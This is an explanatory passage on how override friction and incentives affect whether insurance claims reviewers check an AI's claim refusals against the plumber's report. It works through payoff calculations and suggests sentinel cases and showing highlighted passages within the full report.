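If an employer defines compliance as agreeing with the AI, making compliance easy lets staff agree without thinking. For example, a claims reviewer at an insurer can already accept the AI's refusal of a claim with one click. The insurer wants her to read the plumber's report before deciding, so it has to make that easier.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and the report always settles whether it is wrong. If the reviewer accepts without reading, she loses an average of 0.05 × 20, or 1 per case. If she reads, she avoids that loss but has to fill in the override form in 5% of cases. Reading is therefore worth

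0.05 × (F − k)

to her, before counting the effort it takes. With the original form this is 0.6 per case, and with the shorter form it is 0.9. If reading takes effort worth 0.75, she will read with the shorter form but not with the original one.

Friction on overriding can therefore also discourage checking. The reviewer has little reason to look for a mistake if correcting it is nearly as unpleasant as letting it through. O doesn't appear in this calculation because she is certain after reading, so a promise of less blame would not make her read more. That promise would help if the report left her in doubt.

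The insurer loses 100 from a wrong acceptance and 2 from handling an override, so reading is worth 4.9 per case to it. If reading takes effort worth 2, the insurer would want her to read every report, but she would read none, even with the shorter form. It could pay her to look for mistakes, for instance with bonuses for sentinel cases, or reduce the effort of reading.

An insurer can make an AI recommendation easier to check by displaying the relevant passage of the plumber's report beside it. But if the system misread the report, it may also select the wrong passage. A reviewer who sees a convincing quotation about gradual wear may never reach the sentence about a burst pipe on the next page. The insurer should therefore show the passage within the full report, and sometimes test reviewers on old claims where the decisive sentence is outside the highlighted passage. If reviewers catch far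 fewer of the AI's errors on those claims than on others, they are reading only what the software has highlighted.
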